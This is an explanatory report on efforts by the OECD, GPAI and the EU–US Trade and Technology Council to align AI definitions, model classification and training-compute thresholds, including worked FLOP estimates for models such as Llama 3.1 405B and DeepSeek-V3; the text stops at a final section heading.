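# The OECD, GPAI and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council: attempts to align AI model classification and compute thresholds

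## The three forums, training compute and export controls in brief

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council (the Council) are forums where governments have tried to coordinate their policies on artificial intelligence. Since 2019 they have produced definitions, classification schemes and glossaries so that officials in different countries can describe AI systems in the same words and sort them by risk. The Council also worked on export controls, the rules a state uses to decide which sensitive technology may leave its territory.

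From 2023, governments began to attach legal duties to AI models according to the amount of computation used to train them. They chose different thresholds, with 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a US executive order. No international agreement sets a common figure, partly because of limits on what the forums can decide.

### Who belongs to each forum and what it can decide

The OECD is the oldest of the three. Twenty governments signed its founding convention in Paris in December 1960, and its *Members and partners* page now lists 38 member countries. The EU takes part under a protocol, while China, India and Brazil are partners without membership. Article 5 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) distinguishes decisions, which bind the members, from recommendations, which do not. Any member can block either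 by objecting, while a member that abstains lets the act go ahead but is not covered by it. A decision binds a member only after that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. In theory, the OECD could adopt a binding compute threshold, but it could not impose one on a government that did not want it. The OECD's central text on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the members revised in 2023 and 2024, is a political commitment without legal force.

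GPAI began in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including the EU, the United States, India and Japan, and has been in an integrated partnership with the OECD since July 2024. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* page lists 46 member countries plus the EU. The countries are the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. GPAI welcomed the newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, at a ministers' meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 (GPAI, 2026). To join, a country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, pay €20,000 a year and get the consent of every existing member. Under GPAI's concept note for its present structure (GPAI, 2024), a plenary of all members meets at least twice a year and makes decisions by consensus. A smaller steering group prepares the plenary's business but takes no decisions. Companies,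 trade unions and civil society groups may speak in the plenary but have no part in its decisions. The plenary approves analyses, reports, guidance documents and frameworks, none of which is legally binding.

Unlike the other two forums, the Council is a series of meetings between the US administration and the European Commission. American and European leaders announced it in June 2021, and it first met in Pittsburgh that September. The US secretaries of state and commerce and the US Trade Representative led the American side, and two executive vice-presidents of the Commission led the European side. Ten working groups continued the work between meetings, including one on technology standards, which covered AI, and one on export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the ministers met six times between 2021 and 2024 and issued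 a joint statement every time but once.

In the first of those statements, the *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, the two sides agreed to cooperate "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either. The US Congress had no formal role in approving what the Council produced, and the Congressional Research Service asked whether such results could last or be enforceable without a basis in US law. The legal scholar Elaine Fahey points out that the European Parliament had no formal role either. An understanding between the two executives could not by itself change legislation on either side.

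The United States and the EU take part in all three forums. China belongs to none of them, so even a threshold that all three endorsed would leave out one of the main countries where companies, including DeepSeek, train large models.

### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from hardware speed, which is measured in operations per second. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips a week, and more chips in practice,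 because chips in real training runs fall well short of their top speed.

For language models there is a shortcut that needs no information about the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers whose learned values make up the model weights), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments that make up the training text). The factor of 6 comes from the two passes each token makes through the network. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, it works back from the prediction error to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The result is an estimate because the formula ignores some smaller items, such as the extra computation needed to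 relate distant parts of a long text to each other.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is an easy case because it is a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure for the training run is also 3.8 × 10^25.

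Many recent models are mixtures of experts. In such a model, parts of each layer consist of several parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes Mixtral 8x7B as its example. Each layer has eight experts, of which two work on any given token, so about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters are active at a time. The computer must keep all 47 billion in memory, but it does only the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter model. In the formula, N is therefore the number of active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens:

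6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters. An official who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters as N would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times the correct figure, and would wrongly place the model above the EU's legal threshold.

Newer models show the same gap between size and training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts Trinity Large, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), at an estimated 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The paper's figure for Qwen3-8B, a dense model with a fiftieth of the parameters, is higher, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because that model was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

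All these estimates cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use more compute for fine-tuning and other improvements. Heim and Koessler would leave this later compute out of a legal count, but not every lawmaker has agreed. Heim and Koessler also note that there is no standard method of measurement.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

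A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, using the planned number of parameters and tokens. An outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the model or its data. Training compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler put the computing bill at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, at what they call optimistic rental prices for 2024.

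Training compute indicates risk only through a chain of correlations: more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities can lead to greater harm if somebody misuses the model or it fails in an important job. Heim and Koessler accept each of these links but consider none of them tight, and they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". As training methods improve, developers also need less compute to reach the same capability, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

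A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. For instance, a rule might require tighter security around the model weights once a model can give substantial help to an untrained person who wants to make a dangerous pathogen. Capability is closer to what regulators worry about, but somebody has to test the model for it, and the result depends on the test and on how hard the testers try to bring the ability out.

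A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm. As a hypothetical example, a government might refuse to accept more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model contributes to a thousand deaths. Two equally capable models could fall on different sides of this limit, because risk also depends on how many people want to do harm with a model and how well a society can defend itself. Regulators would most like to know the risk, but it is much harder to measure than compute.

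Heim and Koessler propose using the measures in sequence. Compute is a first filter that identifies the models whose developers must notify the government and test for dangerous abilities. Capability thresholds then determine the safeguards. They cite as a precedent the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. User numbers help the regulator decide which platforms to examine, but do not prove that a platform is harmful.

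A compute threshold also has an advantage for international coordination, at least on paper, because one government can copy the figure from another's law. Sharing a capability threshold would require both governments to trust the same tests, and sharing a risk threshold would require them to agree on how much harm to tolerate.

### How export controls work

Export controls are much older than modern AI. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as certain machine tools, chemicals and advanced chips. Governments negotiate common lists of controlled items in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which deals with conventional arms and dual-use technology, but each applies them through its own law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on dual-use items. In the EU, a single regulation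 contains the common list of dual-use items, and national authorities decide on individual licences.

Most controls start from the list, which describes each item by technical parameters, such as a chip's processing performance. If an exporter's product matches an entry, it may need a licence for one country but not for another. A licence is the government's permission for a particular export or series of exports, often with conditions on who may use the item. Officials usually approve applications for some destinations and refuse them for others. Licence exceptions, called general export authorisations in the EU, remove the need for individual applications in whole classes of trade. A compute threshold fits this system well because a list entry for model weights can use a number of FLOP as its technical parameter.

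An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item, whether or not the item is on a list. An ordinary pump needs a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities tell the exporter, that the buyer wants it for a chemical weapons programme. Unlike a list entry, such a control does not go out of date when technology improves. However, exporters have to know their customers, and buyers can lie. End-use monitoring addresses that weakness by checking, before or after delivery, that the declared user has the item and uses it for the declared purpose. The two sides of the Council considered both list-based and end-use controls from the start. In the Pittsburgh statement that USTR published, they planned to exchange good practice on licensing for "listed or non-listed sensitive items".

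Sending a controlled file abroad counts as an export, even though nothing physical is shipped. US law also covers what officials call deemed exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in its own office, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, and the company may need a licence. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. EU law has no general rule of this kind and mostly applies when technology leaves EU territory. The difference could matter a good deal for AI, because people of many nationalities work in the same laboratories and the most valuable product is a set of files.

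### Four levels of convergence

Governments can mean very different things when they announce that they have aligned their approaches to AI. The table lists four levels of alignment, from least to most demanding.

| Level | What two jurisdictions have in common | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | Definitions of terms such as "AI system" | Which models the law singles out |
| Same classes of model | A special category for the same kind of model, such as the most capable general ones | Where the category begins |
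| Same trigger number | The figure at which the category begins | What follows for the developer |
| Same legal consequence | Equivalent duties above that figure | How strictly officials enforce them |

The EU's AI Act and the US executive order of 2023 both singled out general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of compute, but they set different thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold and below the US one, while DeepSeek-V3 is below both. A common threshold would remove that mismatch, but the laws could still impose different obligations. One might require a developer to assess a model's risks, while another forbids the developer to send the weights abroad without a licence.

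Forums that work by consensus can most easily reach the first level, a shared definition, because it places few constraints on governments. A shared numerical threshold limits their freedom to decide which companies to regulate. Shared consequences usually require new legislation, which none of the OECD, GPAI or the Council has the power to pass.

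## 2019 to 2023: the OECD's definition and classification of AI systems

### The Recommendation of 2019

The OECD started its policy work on AI with a technology forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy decided to form an expert group to propose principles for trustworthy AI, and more than 50 people joined. The OECD's list of participants includes officials from the US State and Commerce departments, two from the European Commission, and delegates from Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members. The group also included people from IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI, trade unions and privacy organisations, but nobody from China.

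The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the OECD's background note to the Recommendation. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. A month later, at their Osaka summit, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from it. China is a G20 member, so the OECD's language reached a government that belongs to none of the three forums.

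The first part of the Recommendation asks everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to pursue benefits for people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, explain how their systems work, keep them robust and safe, and take responsibility for their proper functioning. The second part asks governments to invest in research, widen access to data and computing infrastructure, let companies test systems in controlled settings, prepare workers for change, and cooperate across borders, for instance on technical standards.

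The text contains no threshold and no special class of model. Computing power appears only as infrastructure that people need access to. When the members revised the principles in May 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or switch off a system that risks causing undue harm. They also added passages on disinformation and on misuse outside a system's intended purpose, but they still did not create a category for the most powerful models.

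### The definition and its revision in 2023

The principles apply to "AI systems", so the OECD had to define the term. Its 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. By 2023 that wording fit chatbots and image generators poorly, and the members replaced it on 8 November.

The OECD gives a reason for each change. Objectives may now be "explicit or implicit", because a system can learn an objective from examples without anyone writing it down. Under the new definition, a system infers from its input how to produce an output, and the input may come from people or machines. The definition now refers to adaptiveness because some systems keep changing after their release. "Physical" replaced "real" for clarity and to match other international texts.

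The members also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI. Karathanasis (2023), on AI-Regulation.com, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who notes that content is technically a subset of predictions, recommendations or decisions. On that reading, the earlier definition already covered generative systems.

In its *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system*, the OECD (2024) gives the definition a narrow purpose, which is to establish what counts as an AI system under the Recommendation. EU lawmakers used nearly the same wording to determine which products fall under a binding law.

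### How much of the wording went into law

The EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act when the OECD changed its definition. Two days later, IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) cited a Euractiv news report that the new text would be the basis for the Act's definition. The European Parliament's draft already resembled the older OECD wording. Karathanasis found four words in the new OECD text that the draft lacked: "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness". All four ideas are in the final Act, whose definitions the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page.

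| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, since November 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Mechanism | Not specified | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | Same as OECD 2023 |
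| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Same as OECD 2019 |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | A system "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

The Act thus kept a phrase on autonomy that the OECD had just dropped. The OECD's text now covers autonomy in a separate second sentence, as a matter of degree, while the Act makes it part of the test for whether something is an AI system. The Act's preamble explains that AI systems have "some degree of independence" from human involvement (*Recital 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Read literally, the Act would not cover a program with no such independence, but the OECD's wording does not clearly exclude one.

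The same recital calls for a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, for the sake of legal certainty and international convergence. But it also excludes systems that merely execute rules written entirely by people, and the OECD's definition does not state this exclusion. How far the two differ in practice depends on what "infers" means, which the EU has its own bodies to decide. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) refer readers to the OECD's memorandum for the phases of a system's life. They also count quantum computers and biological systems that provide computing capacity as machines. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

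Congress put a near copy of the OECD's 2019 definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the 2023 executive order reused the Act's wording. The US definition therefore comes from an older edition of the OECD text than the EU's. The two sides later worked on a shared list of AI terms through the Trade and Technology Council.

None of these versions distinguishes a spam filter from the largest language model, so the AI Act needed further definitions. Article 3 describes a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It also defines "floating-point operation", the unit of the Act's compute threshold. The OECD's definition has no counterpart to either term. It gave governments many of the same words, which is the first of the four levels of convergence, but they still needed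 a way to sort AI systems into classes.

### The classification framework of 2022

The *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, published in February 2022, is essentially a long questionnaire (OECD, 2022). An official fills it in for a specific use of an AI system to identify the policy questions the system raises. More than 60 experts worked on it from 2020. One of the three chairs was Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had taken part in the earlier expert group on behalf of OpenAI.

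The OECD thought governments could use the framework to describe their own systems in public registers of algorithms, and that officials in fields such as health or finance could add more detailed questions. It thought the answers could also inform later work on risk assessment and AI incident reporting. By the time the framework was published, Britain's medicines regulator and its institute for evaluating treatments were adapting it to help triage AI products for assessment.

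The framework has 37 criteria in five dimensions. The OECD expects users to have trouble finding objective and consistent information for 13 of the criteria.

| Dimension | Main criteria | Criteria for which information may be lacking |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Users' competence; people affected; ability to opt out or challenge the output; human rights and democratic values; well-being, society and environment | Potential to displace human labour |
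| Economic Context | Industrial sector; business function; business model; effect on critical functions; breadth of deployment | Technical maturity |
| Data & Input | Method of collection; origin; how often the data change; rights in the data; whether the data identify people | Structure; format; scale; quality and appropriateness |
| AI Model | Information available about the model; type of model; method of building it; evolution during use; central or distributed training; transparency and explainability | Licensing rights; whether it labels data or generates new data; one model or several; development and maintenance; fixed or probabilistic results |
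| Task & Output | Tasks; autonomy of action; area of application | Combination of tasks; evaluation methods |

Most criteria have a short list of possible answers. Autonomy of action, for example, has four levels. At the lowest, a person can use or ignore the system's output. At the second, the system acts if a person agrees. At the third, it acts unless a person vetoes the action. At the highest, it acts without human involvement. Breadth of deployment ranges from a pilot project to use across many countries and sectors.

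The framework also links the criteria to the principles in the Recommendation. The criterion on development and maintenance, for instance, matters for accountability. A developer that offers many customers the same finished model is usually in the best position to manage most of the risks, but if a customer retrains the model, many of those responsibilities move to the customer. EU lawmakers later had to divide duties in much the same way between model developers and the companies that build on their models.

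Three of the dimensions (data, model and task) can apply to a system "in the lab", before deployment. The other two, People & Planet and Economic Context, mostly make sense only once someone has chosen a use for it.

### A credit-scoring system, step by step

One of the framework's examples is a system that helps a bank decide whether to grant a loan. It combines rules written by experts with records of past repayments to produce a score for each applicant.

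The classification starts with the users, who are bank employees without special training, and the people affected, who are the applicants and cannot opt out. The system could affect equal treatment, property rights, and economic and social rights. For the economic context, the sheet lists a for-profit use in the financial sector, with broad deployment and mature technology. The system counts as critical because a disruption would affect essential services.

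Some of the data come from the applicant, some from observed payments, and some, such as earlier credit ratings, from calculations on other data. They include fixed facts, salaries that the bank updates from time to time, and daily payments. The data are personal and identify the applicant by name. The experts could not judge the quality of the data.

The model is proprietary and combines human rules with patterns learned from data. It continues to adapt as new data arrive. Its main task is forecasting. Its autonomy is low, meaning it acts on its output only if a person agrees.

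The completed sheet identifies four areas to examine for trouble: identifiable people, no way to opt out, a critical service and possible discrimination. The official does not add up the answers, and the sheet does not determine whether the system is too risky to use or what the bank must do. The AI Act, by contrast, classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and attaches duties to them.

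Some entries on the experts' sheet are puzzling. The experts listed credit scoring under "human language technologies" and answered "yes" to the question of whether the system consists of one model or several.

### How the OECD tested the framework

In June 2021 the OECD published a draft for public comment, with four dimensions instead of the later five. The OECD (2021) wanted to know, among other things, whether people could classify systems consistently and reliably with the core criteria, so it invited them to classify one of seven systems in an online survey. The seven included the credit-scoring system, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, a voice assistant and a tool that finds icebergs in satellite images.

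The OECD received more than 850 responses, but only 151 people finished classifying one of the seven systems. It then measured how often respondents gave the same answer about the same system. Agreement was highest, at 85% on average, on whether personal data identify people. It was 78% for the system's task, 56% for its level of autonomy and 52% for the quality of the data. Many answers to technical questions were blank or uncertain, including 31% of those on whether a model generates new data or labels existing data.

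The OECD concluded that respondents classified the social and economic criteria significantly more consistently than the technical ones. The gap is not very large, though, since a simple average of the published scores is about 70% for the first two dimensions and 65% for the other three. The samples were also small (seven people classified the iceberg tool), and respondents could agree on a wrong answer.

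In response, the OECD reworded several questions and flagged criteria that had drawn inconsistent answers. It did not flag autonomy or how the model was built, although both averaged only 56%.

People agreed more about specific systems, such as the credit scorer, than about more general ones, such as the voice assistant, which is a more useful finding for the later debate on thresholds. None of the seven systems was a general language model.

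### What the framework cannot do

The experts classified one such model, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It can in theory support applications in any sector, so they had to pick a use before they could fill in the questionnaire. They chose creative writing, and classified the system as having untrained users who can opt out, narrow deployment, low autonomy and no critical function. The OECD notes that a medical advice application built on the same model would need different treatment. A developer with a newly trained general model and no particular use in mind cannot complete the questionnaire.

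This was deliberate. The OECD argued that an AI system's risks depend strongly on its application, and it wanted a tool that ordinary officials could use with the information they were likely to have, although a more accurate assessment would have required more detail. It left the ranking of risks to a later project because some criteria depend on each other and the experts had not yet worked out how to combine them. A proper risk assessment would also need information on a company's governance and safeguards, which the framework does not cover.

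The OECD considered generality, a system's ability to perform several tasks, including some it was not trained to do. It found "no single indicator of generality" and suggested looking at three criteria together: the scale of the data, how the model is developed and maintained, and the combination of tasks. All three are among the 13 criteria for which the OECD expected information to be lacking.

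"Scale" in the framework means the size of the dataset in bytes, which is a poor substitute for training compute. The experts classed GPT-3's data as "very large", a label that starts at one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. GPT-3's dataset cannot have been that large, because Llama 3.1 405B, released four years later and trained on far more text, used 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes, some 16,000 times less than an exabyte. Llama's dataset and DeepSeek-V3's would both fall into a gap in the OECD's scale, between "medium" (hundreds of gigabytes) and "large" (tens of petabytes). The OECD's criterion therefore doesn't distinguish between the two models, although they fall on opposite sides of the EU's compute threshold.

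The main objection to classifying AI only by its use is that the classification can come too late for general models. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model can describe its customers and its business, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or repair the model. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use into four levels of risk, but EU lawmakers came to accept this objection and added separate rules for general-purpose AI models to the final Act. Heim and Koessler likewise argue for using training compute as a first filter, applied to a model before anyone knows how people will use it. The OECD's approach, however, covers harms that a compute threshold would miss. For example, a credit-scoring system may need very little compute and still treat thousands of applicants unfairly.

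The framework is even less useful for export controls. It excludes AI systems used in military contexts, which are a central concern of those controls, and it does not cover a system's country of destination or who holds the model weights.

When it launched the classification framework in February 2022, the OECD (2022) planned to refine the criteria using more real systems, develop a framework for assessing risk and create a common format for reporting incidents. It has since set up a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD's timeline of its AI work to 2024 lists no revised edition of the classification framework, and the 2022 text still contains the old definition of an AI system. The OECD addressed compute thresholds only later, in a survey of experts.

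### Measuring national computing capacity

The OECD separately studies the computing power that countries have available for AI. Its page on AI compute lists an October 2025 article in which Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues call on governments and industry to measure and map the infrastructure so that countries can judge how ready they are for AI. In another article, from December 2025, Charles Martinet and Yohann Ralle propose that mid-sized economies pool their talent and computing power to depend less on the dominant AI powers. Both articles address the risk that a country may have too little compute, whereas a threshold singles out developers that use a great deal of it.

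The two measurements also differ in kind. A national inventory would count chips and data centres, but it would not show whether developers used the chips to train one large model, train fifty small ones or answer users' questions. A developer can also rent chips abroad, in which case training its model would use none of its home country's capacity.

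## 2021 to 2024: the Trade and Technology Council's AI roadmap and shared vocabulary

### Pittsburgh and Paris-Saclay

The United States and the EU had both endorsed the OECD's Recommendation on AI before they created the Trade and Technology Council, and they used it as their starting point at the Council's first meeting, in Pittsburgh in September 2021. In a statement on AI, which USTR published as an annex to the main text, they agreed that regulation should be proportionate to the risks of "the different uses of AI". The OECD's experts took much the same approach in their classification framework a few months later.

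The Americans also acknowledged the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, which would impose requirements on high-risk uses. The Europeans acknowledged the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was preparing for organisations that build or use AI. In much of its later work on AI, the Council tried to connect the draft law with the voluntary guidance.

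The Pittsburgh plans were modest. Officials would discuss how to measure properties such as accuracy and bias, explore AI techniques that protect privacy, and study the effects of AI on jobs. The two sides jointly opposed only one use of AI, rights-violating social scoring, in which authorities rate people on their behaviour. The Council had no power to ban the practice, but the AI Act later banned certain kinds of it.

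At the second meeting, in Paris-Saclay in May 2022, ministers announced a subgroup on AI within the working group on technology standards. Their *EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) tasked the subgroup with writing a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI and managing its risks, with a draft due at the next meeting. The two sides also wanted a shared repository of metrics and "interoperable terminology" for technical properties, such as robustness, and for properties that depend on people and their surroundings, such as safety. The Commission, European standards experts and NIST had already begun to cooperate on some of this.

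### The three strands of the roadmap

Ministers issued the *Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management* at their third meeting, held outside Washington on 5 December 2022. The Commission had sent member states a draft dated 25 November, which is included in the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). The roadmap had three strands, each with its own group of experts.

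The first strand was vocabulary. The experts were to compare how the main EU and US documents and international standards used certain terms, and then work towards compatible definitions. The draft's examples included "risk", "harm", "risk threshold", "bias", "robustness" and "security". It pointed the experts to existing work by the OECD, NIST, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE, and to the proposed AI Act.

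The second strand covered technical standards and tools. Standards matter a great deal in the EU because the AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. If European and American companies used the same international standards, a developer might run one set of tests for both markets. The experts' first task was to identify the international standards that mattered to either side and check how actively each side took part in writing them, beginning with trustworthiness, bias and risk management.

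The repository promised at Paris-Saclay was also part of this strand. It was to be a public website with metrics and methods for measuring trustworthiness. The experts first had to agree on criteria for which metrics and methods to include. The draft suggested that the repository could add to similar work at the OECD and might cover the environmental effects of AI.

In the third strand, the two sides planned to build a tracker of existing and emerging risks, based on data about incidents and harms, and to develop compatible tests for those risks. The draft warns that a system's accuracy alone does not show whether it is fit to deploy, because that depends on where people will use it and what harm its errors could do. The draft also mentions the "emergent capabilities of large deep learning systems" as a difficulty for evaluators. This is the closest it comes to the later concern with the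 most powerful models, but it lists these capabilities among other technical problems and attaches no special category or duty to them.

The draft assigned the work to the three expert groups but set no date for comparing terms. It did specify that the two sides could still disagree on who should assess an AI system's risks, whether companies should have a legal duty to set up a risk management system, and how much to leave to voluntary measures. The AI Act and the NIST framework differ on all three.

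The negotiators also protected their freedom to regulate. They agreed that the metrics in the repository would not constrain either side's activities, and the Europeans wanted to specify "regulatory" activities. Another sentence committed both sides to international standards, subject to the needs of their legal systems. The Americans wanted to add "in relation to standardisation", which would apparently have narrowed that exception.

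### Why the ambassadors delayed the December 2022 statement

The joint statement was not legally binding, but the Commission still needed the member states to endorse it. Their ambassadors to the EU, who prepare the decisions of the Council of the EU, first considered the text on 23 November 2022, when they heard from the Commission and agreed to return to it (Council of the European Union, *Summary Record*, 2022). They discussed revised versions on 30 November and 1 December, and asked for further revision both times (Council of the European Union, *Summary Record*, 2023). All the member states approved a third revision in writing on 5 December, the day of the ministerial meeting (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2022).

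The ambassadors therefore withheld their approval twice, which is milder than a formal rejection. The official records give no reason.

The most likely explanation is a dispute over the US Inflation Reduction Act. The law, passed in August 2022, offered generous subsidies for green products, some only for goods made in North America, and European governments feared that their manufacturers would lose out. Agence Europe's *Europeans get impatient over US Inflation Reduction Act* quoted a draft of 18 November with a paragraph on the law still in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators have not agreed on the wording. The version that the ambassadors discussed on 30 November had only a placeholder for the results of a joint task force and a "commitment to address EU concerns". In the final text, USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*, the two sides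 acknowledge the EU's concerns and promise to address them constructively.

That change fits the explanation but does not prove it. Other passages were also in brackets, including some on economic coercion by China, health data and the testing of machinery. The roadmap is an unlikely cause, because the disagreements marked in its main text concerned only a few words and were between the EU and the United States, not among the member states.

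The subsidy dispute also overshadowed the meeting. Agence Europe's *EU and Washington note tangible progress in work of EU-US Trade and* gave the roadmap two sentences in a long list of other results, including school internet connections in Jamaica and chargers for electric lorries.

### Luleå, Leuven and the list of terms

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same day the ambassadors first sent the draft back. General language models had become a political subject by the time ministers met again in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023 (USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023)). Ministers agreed to give generative AI special emphasis in the work on the roadmap. The Commission's Margrethe Vestager also announced plans for a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, an idea the G7 soon took over.

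The three expert groups, one for each strand, were now at work. The terminology group published the first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of 65 terms the two sides considered essential for understanding risk-based approaches to AI. The standards group had mapped each side's participation in writing international standards.

AI was again one of the easier subjects. Before the Luleå meeting, several member states asked the Commission to reconsider parts of the draft statement, but Agence Europe's *EU and Washington try to find right language on China's uncompetitive practices* reported that their objections were to the passages on China and on investment abroad.

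The fifth meeting, in January 2024, ended without a joint statement. The sixth took place in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024 (White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024)). There the two sides released a second edition of the list, which the experts had revised after asking companies, researchers and civil society groups for comments.

### What common definitions could and could not settle

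A shared list can make official documents easier to compare, but it cannot change the definitions in a law. The table shows how the AI Act and the January 2023 NIST framework treat four terms relevant to classification.

| Term | EU AI Act | NIST framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | An engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs for a given set of objectives | Whether the system has to infer anything |
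| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, good or bad | Whether benefits count |
| Risk tolerance | No definition | The risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives | Who decides how much is acceptable |
| General-purpose AI model | A model with significant generality that can perform a wide range of tasks | No definition | Whether the category exists |

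The definitions in the first row differ because the two sides used different editions of the OECD's definition, although NIST also drew on an ISO standard. Both sides could therefore truthfully say that they followed the OECD, even though they worded the most basic term in the field differently.

The two definitions of risk are close, and a common wording would be easy to find. The difference in the third row is harder to resolve. The AI Act treats the credit-scoring system from the OECD's classification exercise as high-risk, even if the bank using it is comfortable with the risk. Under the NIST framework, the bank decides for itself how much risk it will tolerate, within the limits of other laws. The bank therefore has different obligations in New York and Frankfurt, even if American and European officials define risk in the same way.

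"Risk threshold", a term in the draft roadmap, raises the same difficulty. Officials can agree on what it means without agreeing on where the threshold should be or whether governments or companies should set it.

The last row matters most for compute thresholds. The NIST framework applies to AI systems in general and has no separate class for general-purpose models. The White House created one later that year, in its executive order.

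### The EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute

By the time of the Leuven meeting, each side had a new body with expertise in the most advanced models. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, was preparing to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, tested models and wrote guidance but could not impose rules on companies.

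At Leuven the two bodies agreed to set up a dialogue in which their scientists would exchange information on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), risks and future trends in AI. This was a more promising channel for classifying models than the list of terms, because a common capability threshold requires shared tests. But the agreement did not oblige the AI Office to accept an American test result, or the Institute to use European criteria. It also depended on two executives, one of which came under new leadership nine months later.

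### No compute threshold

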